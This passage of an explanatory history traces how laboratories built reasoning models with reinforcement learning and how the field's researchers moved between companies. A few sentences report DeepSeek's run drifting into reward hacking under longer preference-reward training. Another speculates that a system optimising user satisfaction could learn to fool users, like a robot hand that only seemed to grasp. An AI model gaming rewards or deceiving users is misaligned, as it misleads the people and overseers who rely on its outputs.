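3. It sampled about 600,000 correct solutions from the result, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the model to imitate both.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which combined verifiable rewards with learned models of helpfulness and safety.

The table shows how each step changed R1's scores on AIME and on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers people would prefer.

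| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After step 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After step 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After step 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After step 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Training the model to imitate the rewritten examples lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The last step barely changed the AIME score but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points.

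DeepSeek still needed preference rewards, the method that alignment teams had developed, at least for tasks without a checkable answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

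To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, and it kept 66,000 pairs that had a clear result. People had made these comparisons for InstructGPT.

### DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's method and gave it up

DeepSeek's researchers tried a method inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They had a model divide its answers into steps, used a value model to help search through possible steps, and trained both models on the solutions they found. They planned to repeat this so that better models would produce better searches.

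The method did not scale. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when the team limited how many the search could explore, it sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model that was hard to train. Search guided by a finished value model did help at test time, but the team could not reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of steady improvement.

DeepSeek also failed to get good results from rewarding individual steps, which Lightman and colleagues had recommended in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned grader of steps invites reward hacking. The team added that its failures do not prove that either approach is incapable of producing good reasoning models. DeepSeek's results do show that a laboratory could match o1 without using either one.

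### DeepSeek's team came from language models

*DeepSeek-R1* credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with creating R1-Zero and showing that rewards for correct answers alone lead to long chains of thought. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics.

None of the three was known for work on games. Guo had worked on language models for computer code, and Wang on grading the steps of mathematical solutions. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training language models to do mathematics, had interns as its first three authors: Wang and Qihao Zhu from Peking University, and Zhihong Shao from Tsinghua University. At least eight of its 11 authors are among the 18 core contributors to R1.

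Formal proof is a partial exception, because Song, Shao, Zhu and several other core contributors had worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 system that used tree search to write proofs in Lean. It was one project among many for most of them, but they had used tree search successfully before they abandoned it for R1.

DeepSeek's beliefs are more closely tied to game research than its researchers are. Its suspicion of human examples is close to the lesson many researchers took from AlphaZero, and its decision to scale up a simple algorithm resembles the Dota team's. Brown describes R1-Zero as "GRPO scaled up" in the Stanford lecture. DeepSeek's researchers could have reached these beliefs by reading about AlphaZero or from their own experiments, without having built a game-playing program.

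### Anthropic and extended thinking

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, had worked on OpenAI's early preference-tuning experiments. Anthropic's founders therefore knew reinforcement learning well, but mainly as a way to make models follow human judgments.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), users could switch the extra thinking on or off, and developers could limit how many tokens it used. The same model gave both quick and slow answers, whereas OpenAI then sold its reasoning models separately from GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy on mathematics problems rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, much as OpenAI had found with o1.

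Anthropic also tested the equivalent of 256 separate attempts at each question and used a learned scoring model to choose among them. The method scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI had done much the same with o1. Anthropic did not include the method in the released product.

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had played Pokémon Red on the Game Boy and won badges from three of the game's bosses, while an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the first house. The company presented the game as a test of whether the model could pursue a goal over tens of thousands of actions, and credited the result to extended thinking and agent training.

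Anthropic has disclosed much less about its training than DeepSeek, so some of the best public evidence comes from its job adverts. In *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, Anthropic said that its Horizons team leads its reinforcement learning research and had significant effects on the coding and autonomy of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, before o1, so Anthropic was apparently already using reinforcement learning by then to improve its models' abilities, especially in programming and acting independently.

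In later adverts, Anthropic makes similar claims for each generation of models. It credited its reinforcement learning teams with significant effects on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it has since released the Claude Fable 5 models. Horizons is now part of a larger reinforcement learning organization, which Anthropic refers to in *Full Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning*. Anthropic says the organization aims to study very long tasks and continual learning, broaden the supply of training data and environments, fully automate software engineering, and train the main production model. It is less clear which individuals have led this work.

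Anthropic's best-known recruit from games is Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on MuZero and AlphaProof. He announced the move in October 2024, after ten years at Google DeepMind, where he had also worked on reinforcement learning for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only four months later. He may well have contributed to it, but he could not have started Anthropic's reinforcement learning program, which had already helped produce Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gives his title, member of technical staff, to researchers of very different seniority, so his role is hard to infer from it.

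In the podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, Schrittwieser discussed AlphaGo's lessons for today's agents, including combining search and learning on a large scale. This shows that he sees a connection between his old work and his new field, but it is not evidence that Anthropic trains Claude with tree search.

Anthropic had other links to the games researchers. John Schulman, who created PPO, worked there from August 2024 to February 2025, although he said he had moved there to concentrate on alignment. Max Schwarzer, whose doctorate was in reinforcement learning and who led post-training for o1 and o3, joined only in March 2026. Anthropic is a less clear comparison than DeepSeek because, although its founders came from language models and alignment, two important figures from games research worked there in the months before it released its first reasoning model.

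### Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI

The Beijing company Moonshot AI presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1, and its method was simplified in much the same way. Moonshot reported that it had matched o1 with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without tree search, value models or rewards for individual steps.

Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, is a language researcher who helped develop Transformer-XL and XLNet, two influential language models of 2019. But his team had more mixed backgrounds. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lists Yuxin Wu and Qucheng Gong among Kimi k1.5's authors. Their names also appear on a 2017 Facebook paper about ELF, a platform for training programs to play strategy games. Another Kimi k1.5 author, Chenjun Xiao, had published research on Monte Carlo tree search. The author list does not show how much these researchers shaped the method,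 which did not use tree search.

Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024 and the full version in March 2025. Training began with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where one program checked the mathematical answers and another ran the code against tests. A second stage used a general reward model to improve other abilities. DeepSeek followed the same order. The team's leader at the time, Junyang Lin, had previously worked on pretraining models for language and images.

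xAI is the exception among these companies, since researchers from games and mathematics helped found it. Igor Babuschkin had worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Yuhuai Wu was the second author of the AlphaGeometry paper and had also helped develop the Self-Taught Reasoner, the Stanford method that a source compared to OpenAI's Strawberry. xAI added a reasoning mode to its Grok 3 model in February 2025, within a few days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Grok 4, released that July, it said it had run reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, and had extended verifiable training data well beyond mathematics and code. It has published much less detail than DeepSeek, so there is no way to tell whether its founders' experience led it to train differently. It did not get there noticeably sooner than laboratories without such founders.

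Laboratories without famous game-playing programs could also hire researchers who had worked on reinforcement learning at other companies. Yunhao Tang studied reinforcement learning algorithms at DeepMind, developed the first version of online reinforcement learning for Meta's Llama models, and researched reasoning at Mistral before joining Anthropic's pretraining team.

### The advantage of going second

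DeepSeek concluded that training a model to reason required hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, enough computing power, and a pretrained model that already had the potential to reason. Its results support this, since the method failed on its weaker models and worked on its stronger ones, without tree search or a team of researchers who had worked on games. The laboratories also needed reinforcement learning algorithms that researchers had first tested on games and simulated robots, but those were public by 2024.

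However, every laboratory in this comparison released its reasoning model after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. A team that knows a method works has reason to keep going after early failures and can rule out many alternatives. The comparison therefore shows that others could build reasoning models without a background in game-playing research, but not that they would have done so as early as OpenAI did.

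DeepSeek might not have been far behind in any case, since it had published GRPO seven months before o1. But OpenAI's leaders had been convinced since the first RLSlow results in mid-2023, and had committed people and chips to the idea while it was still unproven. If experience with games made a difference, it was most likely by making Pachocki and Sidor willing to scale up reinforcement learning before anyone else had shown that it would work.

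## The contest for reasoning researchers, 2025–2026

In mid-2025 Meta still had no reasoning model. Its Llama 4 models had done worse than expected, and it kept delaying the largest. On June 30 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. He named 11 people Meta had recruited, most of them from OpenAI and Google, and said he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

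### The people Meta hired

Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi had left OpenAI for Meta a few days earlier, according to Fortune (2025). In his memo, Zuckerberg also named Trapit Bansal, whom he credited with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought. He named two people from Google as well, Jack Rae, who had led the work on Gemini's thinking models, and Pei Sun, who had worked on Gemini's post-training and reasoning. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence laboratory in mid-July, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), whose headline misnames the laboratory. Later that month Zuckerberg made Zhao the laboratory's chief scientist. By then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in two months, Fortune (2025) reported.

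OpenAI lists Zhao, Ren, Bansal, Wei and Chung among o1's 21 foundational contributors, so Meta had hired almost a quarter of that group in about three weeks. Yu appears further down the credits.

Meta recruited none of the eight senior o1 researchers with a clear background in games, control or formal proof. Among its recruits, Bansal came closest to that background, having co-written the 2017 paper on self-play with Pachocki and Sidor. Most of the others were known for language models, post-training or models that handle images and sound. Semafor inferred from their résumés that Meta wanted reasoning models that could also work with voice and images. But Meta may also have made offers to veterans of the games projects and been turned down.

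By the end of August, Field (2025) was asking in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* whether Zuckerberg could keep the people he had recruited. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, had a new startup by January 2026. Rae seems to have stayed longer, since *Jack Rae*, a profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer, describes him as a researcher at Meta.

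### What Meta paid, and what people said it paid

The best-documented sum is the $14.3 billion that Meta invested in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new division. The money bought a stake in a company, so it is weak evidence of researchers' pay.

The $100 million figure came from Altman, a competitor of Meta. He said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses that large, and even more in annual pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Zhao signed with Meta ten days later and soon became its chief scientist.

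Meta disputed the figure. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). But Bosworth acknowledged that a few leadership roles commanded a premium, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, would receive $200 million over several years. A Meta spokesperson said people had misrepresented the company's pay packages.

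These accounts can be reconciled because a signing bonus is a single payment on arrival, whereas a package can include years of salary and shares that depend on staying. Meta probably offered a few people packages worth $100 million or more, but that does not mean it offered signing bonuses of that size or made such offers to ordinary researchers.

OpenAI responded by paying more. Altman told staff in a memo that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries", but he also hinted that the company was reviewing its pay, Semafor reported. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says increases followed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also ended a holding period for new employees' shares. That makes a job there more attractive, but employees may also lose less money by leaving early.

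Jerry Tworek, who led o1, thought high pay also had a downside for research. He told an interviewer that people with so much to lose avoid risky projects and look for quick successes. The Decoder pointed out that the change to OpenAI's shares might help, because new employees would have less to lose if a risky project failed.

Money did not reliably keep people at Google either. Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI about two years after Google brought him back in an expensive deal.

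### Where o1's senior researchers went

The table gives the last confirmed employer of each of the 28 foundational contributors and research leaders on o1's credits page, with the date of the evidence. For those at Meta, the date is when they joined, and some may have moved again.

| Last confirmed employer | Foundational contributors | Research leaders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Noam Brown (June 2025) | Jakub Pachocki (2026), Mark Chen (2026), Lukasz Kaiser (October 2025) |
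| Meta | Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren, Shengjia Zhao (June 2025), Hyung Won Chung, Jason Wei (July 2025) | none |
| Anthropic | Max Schwarzer (March 2026) | none |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (September 2026) | none |
| Core Automation | none | Jerry Tworek (August 2026) |
| Periodic Labs | none | Liam Fedus (September 2025) |
| Unknown | Ilge Akkaya, Karl Cobbe, Ahmed El-Kishky, Jonathan Gordon, Lukas Kondraciuk, Vineet Kosaraju, Hunter Lightman, Giambattista Parascandolo, Mostafa Rohaninejad, Daniel Selsam, Francis Song, Kevin Yu, Wenda Zhou | Szymon Sidor, Wojciech Zaremba |

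The evidence for the OpenAI row varies in quality. In notes on a 2026 podcast, Chiang calls Pachocki the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models from Transformers to Reasoners and Beyond* introduces Kaiser as a research scientist at the company. Labindex, an unofficial directory, lists Chen as chief research officer. Many of the people in the last row may also still work at OpenAI.

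At least nine of the 28 had left OpenAI, including Sutskever, who left before o1's release. Seven of the nine were foundational contributors, a third of that group. The other two, Tworek and Liam Fedus, were research leaders. Tworek was the most senior of the project's seven research leaders. Fedus left in March 2025 and co-founded the startup Periodic Labs. Another 15 people are unaccounted for, so the number of departures could be much higher.

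OpenAI also regained researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup led by its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Barret Zoph, whom OpenAI lists under executive leadership for o1, returned in January 2026 with Luke Metz, another o1 contributor, and Sam Schoenholz, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks, while Murati said her company had parted ways with Zoph.

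### Tworek's case for learning that never stops

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to look for a different kind of model, while most of the researchers who moved between large laboratories could go on training much the same kind. In January 2026, after nearly seven years at the company, he told colleagues that he wanted to try research that was hard to do there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

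Tworek's main technical objection is that current models stop learning. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and developers release it with those weights fixed. The model can use whatever it reads during a conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may make it again in a later conversation unless someone repeats the correction or retrains the model. Tworek argues that people have no separate learning mode, and that models will remain limited until they can also learn continuously.

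He once believed that scaling reinforcement learning would lead directly to artificial general intelligence. The Decoder reports that the results fell short of his expectations, and that he now thinks continual learning and the ability to perceive images, sound and other kinds of input are also necessary. He still expects artificial general intelligence by 2029. His change of mind carries some weight because he led OpenAI's most successful attempt at scaling reinforcement learning on a language model.

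Tworek also objects to the industry's dependence on the Transformer. He thinks it can still be improved, but finds entirely new designs more interesting. His company, Core Automation, aims to develop architectures that scale better and learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It also aims to automate its own research, so that small teams with capable AI agents can do the work of large organizations. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million and had attracted people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

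One answer to Tworek is that a system can adapt without changing its weights. A model that keeps notes on its mistakes and reads them before each task has, in a sense, learned from them. But the notes have to fit into the text the model can process at once, and reading about a skill is not always enough to acquire it.

Another answer is that existing methods can keep training a system when necessary. AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on hard problems, but this took a great deal of computation. OpenAI Five could train through changes to Dota 2 only because engineers repeatedly modified the model, a process they called "surgery". These examples therefore support Tworek's view that today's methods do continual learning badly.

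### Silver's case against human data

David Silver left Google DeepMind in the same month, after working on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof. He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had set out his argument the previous spring in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which divides recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, programs mastered games by trial and error but could not cope with open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became far more general by learning from text but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. An era of experience should combine that generality with the ability to discover.

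They argue that the best human text will soon run out, and that it cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. Preference tuning adds a further limit, because when a person judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn a strategy that the person underrates. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, so they might have marked it down, but it proved key to winning the game.

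Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that measure consequences. Instead of asking an expert to rate a cake recipe, a developer could ask the people who ate the cake. An assistant for health could use heart rate and sleep, and one for language learning could use exam results. A neural network would combine these signals to suit the user's goal. In its simplest form, the reward might be

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

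where each $s_k$ is a measured signal and $w_k$ is its weight. The system learns to increase $r$, while a slower process adjusts the weights according to whether users are satisfied.

Suppose a fitness assistant gives exercise a weight of 0.8 and sleep 0.2. A punishing plan that gains 10 points for exercise and loses 5 for sleep scores 7.0, while a gentler plan that gains 4 for exercise and 3 for sleep scores 3.8, so the assistant recommends the punishing plan. If exhausted users complain and the weights change to 0.4 for exercise and 0.6 for sleep, the punishing plan scores 1.0 and the gentler plan scores 3.4, so the assistant recommends the gentler plan.

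This is closer to preference tuning than it sounds, because people still decide what counts as success, after seeing the results. Silver and Sutton argue that the process could correct a badly chosen reward before it does much harm, although they accept that it cannot guarantee perfect alignment. The process also depends on users reporting accurately. A system that tries to satisfy its users might learn to fool them, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

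Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that a system acting independently for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They expect that shift because they think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. But they also say that learning from the physical world takes time, which could slow any process of AI improving itself.

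### How far reasoning models already answer Silver

Much of this argument does not apply to reasoning models. When the reward is verifiable, a solution only has to pass the check, even if nobody likes or understands it. Silver and Sutton recognize this and cite DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the transition may have begun. Their objection is strongest for tasks such as giving advice, where developers still rely on people's judgments or on models trained to imitate those judgments.

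Models trained on human text can produce results that people did not already know, as AlphaProof Nexus did by solving open problems. Pretraining gives such systems a starting point, and search, checking and further training can take them beyond it.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the paper. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin say its planned "superlearner" will skip pretraining and discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that will run out, and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel.

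Getting started is difficult because random text almost never earns a reward. A model that picks at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>47</sup> attempts. Even AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, began with human text and proofs.

Starting with motor skills could help, because a simulated body can earn rewards for small improvements. AlphaGo Zero succeeded after starting from nothing, but Go came with complete rules and a clear winner. It is an open question whether a system could progress from movement to language and science without human text, and how much computing that would take.

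Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in April 2026, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed with Nvidia and Google among the other investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). The British government also invested through its Sovereign AI fund, which gives startups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Google, Silver's former employer, now owns a share of his company, and in July it agreed to supply the company with computing power.

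In September Silver brought in six people with the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of those, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with him on the StarCraft II program AlphaStar. Oh, who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Other veterans of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero had left to found Reflection AI.

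### Scattered teams and shared methods

The recruiting of 2025 came too late to explain how the basic method spread. At least six of OpenAI's competitors had presented reasoning models by the end of February, four months before Zuckerberg's memo. They were able to build them from published research and the example of o1.

Researchers can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which training problems work, how to keep a long training run stable and which ideas have already failed. Meta had the most to gain from such knowledge because it had large amounts of computing power but no reasoning model. It also hired a group who had worked together, which is more useful than hiring the same number of strangers. The list of recruits does not show how much they improved Meta's models.

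The other laboratories may have had less knowledge left to pass on to one another. Ashvin Nair, a core contributor to o1 who moved to the coding company Cursor, has observed that the major laboratories are converging on similar approaches to reinforcement learning, according to Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Recruiting may have contributed to this convergence, but laboratories can also converge because they read the same papers and find that the same simple methods work.

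On balance, the moves did more to break up the teams than to spread their method. OpenAI kept its chief scientist but lost o1's overall leader and at least a third of its foundational contributors. Tworek and Silver, the two best-known departing researchers with a background in reinforcement learning, disagreed about what should come next. Tworek concluded that reinforcement learning on language models was not enough and went looking for new algorithms, while Silver wanted to rely far more on reinforcement learning, without starting from a language model.

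## What changed in research priorities and working culture

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with less than 2% of the computing power it had used for GPT-3. About three years later, xAI was running reinforcement learning (RL) on the scale of pretraining. During that time, the leading laboratories also changed what they trained models to do, entered them in student competitions, began trying to automate their own research and published less about their methods. Veterans of the Dota project helped run OpenAI's research for much of this time, but competition and the success of o1 might have led any managers to make the same changes.

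### How fast reinforcement learning grew

OpenAI has said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, whose full version had come out four months earlier. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI interprets this as RL compute alone. OpenAI's graph supports that interpretation, because it shows an early version of o1 solving about a quarter of the AIME problems with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were all the compute used to train it, it would probably have solved almost none.

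OpenAI has not published RL's share of the total, so the available figures come from other companies. xAI reported in *Grok 4* (2025) that it used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale". According to a secondhand account in Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's estimates.

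| Model | Compute for RL, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | roughly equal |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100% |

The estimate for R1 is probably much too high. It is based on the model generating about 2 trillion tokens during RL, but DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Those answers would have to average nearly 380,000 tokens each, more than the model could generate at once. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the same calculation gives about 0.5%. R1's later rounds of training would add to that, but not enough to reach the original estimate.

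A small starting share fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025. He said every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. However, growth at o3's pace could not last long. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months while pretraining grows fourfold a year, RL reaches 6% of pretraining after four months, 40% after eight and 250% after twelve. It passes pretraining after about ten months, and from then on can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. Epoch AI expected developers to reach this point by about 2026, and xAI claimed to have done so in July 2025. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4's RL had used ten times as much compute as Grok 3's.

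The returns to RL may also be poor at larger scales. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), discusses a calculation that the philosopher Toby Ord made from OpenAI's graphs of o1. With 100 times more RL, accuracy on the AIME rose from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times more test-time compute, it rose from about 20% to 80%. The gain from RL was only about half as large, so Ord estimated that matching the gain from test-time compute would take 10,000 times more RL. Epoch AI cautions that the estimate relies on a few points from graphs without numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the returns since.

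### Pretraining stalled, then recovered

RL also looked good because OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stopped improving. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from RL. SemiAnalysis, in *RL environments and RL for science*, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

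Pretraining then recovered. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that new models assign to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year on average and now rises by about 17%. The test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

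*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques in modern AI as mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. Pachocki had led the Dota project, but by then he was describing RL as secondary to pretraining. This makes it less likely that OpenAI scaled up RL because its leaders were attached to the method they knew best, and more likely that they preferred whatever was improving with more compute.

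### What can be checked improves first

In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Verifiable rewards make this likely, because a developer can write tests for thousands of programming tasks but not for a business plan or a short story.

Laboratories have tried to apply reinforcement learning (RL) to more subjects. xAI extended Grok 4's verifiable data beyond mathematics and code, and said it would next move towards complex real-world problems. Epoch AI thinks that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into new subjects rather than into pushing RL as far as possible in the old ones. Finding suitable tasks has therefore become a large part of the research, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a shortage of them could stop RL from scaling.

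Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but has decided not to because it considers AI that can do AI research, including research on alignment, more urgent. Mathematics has the most reliable checkers of any subject, so the decision must have depended on what OpenAI wanted the models for, not just on what was easiest to check.

### Olympiads and programming contests

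On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limits. It scored 35 points out of 42, which was enough for gold and matched the score of Google's Deep Think. Google's result had stronger outside confirmation because the olympiad's graders marked its proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs.

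The core team was Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. Wei had worked with Brown on Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing program, so two of the three had a background in games. In his announcement, Wei credited general-purpose RL and greater test-time compute. He said the team had needed to go beyond rewards that are easy to verify, because an olympiad proof can run to several pages of ordinary prose. OpenAI did not explain how it scored such proofs during training.

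Results in programming contests followed within two months. OpenAI's models earned a gold-level score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where a specially trained version of o1 had finished in the middle of the field a year earlier. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, they solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team.

The Dota team had also tested its programs in public against professionals, so the use of contests looks like a habit carried over from games, but there are other explanations. Contests have fixed rules, human scores for comparison, and problems that cannot have been in the training data. Google's team under Thang Luong, a language researcher, entered the same olympiad as OpenAI, and xAI advertised Grok 4 with a score of 61.9% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Pachocki had been a competitive programmer before he worked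 on AI, so his interest in contests may be older than his interest in games.

### The automated researcher

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set itself the targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It used "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

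At the start of 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. The organization's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked.

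A subheading in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as agents doing three days' work for every day that people do, but the figure measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full day, as do four agents running in parallel for two hours.

OpenAI's other figures show how much people still do. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. One of the more convincing signs of change is that researchers asked for less help in an internal technical support channel. Several teams also noticed falling attendance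 at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped its sessions to concentrate on other improvements.

OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these figures have grown, because the least automated tasks become the bottleneck. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it five times faster, it then takes 8% of the original time. Everything else still takes 60%, so the project finishes only about 1.5 times as fast.

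Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment. The objection is fair, and the definition is loose enough that the goal would have been difficult to miss. The growth in use is probably real, since OpenAI had to supply the computing power for it, but the figures do not measure how much faster its research became.

Pachocki connects the goal to the older belief in scale, calling automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". He also cites competition, saying OpenAI sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay, he hopes for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that the essay appeared on the same day as the usage figures and three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

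### More measurements, fewer methods

The Dota paper gave the value of each reward, the settings of the training algorithm, the compute used and who did what. For o1, OpenAI published graphs of accuracy against compute without saying how much compute it had used. According to Epoch AI, most leading developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models, with DeepSeek the main exception.

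This secrecy predates reasoning models. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Game researchers had been more open, and the teams behind AlphaGo Zero, Libratus and OpenAI Five all described their methods in detail. Their programs had little commercial value, so they lost little by explaining them.

In 2026 the companies became more open about their progress, though not about how they achieved it. Pachocki published the loss figures because he wanted a measure that companies could share when setting safety limits, even though the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's curve and noted that laboratories rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These curves help outsiders judge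 how fast the field is moving, but they would not help anyone build a model.

### Tworek's complaint about OpenAI

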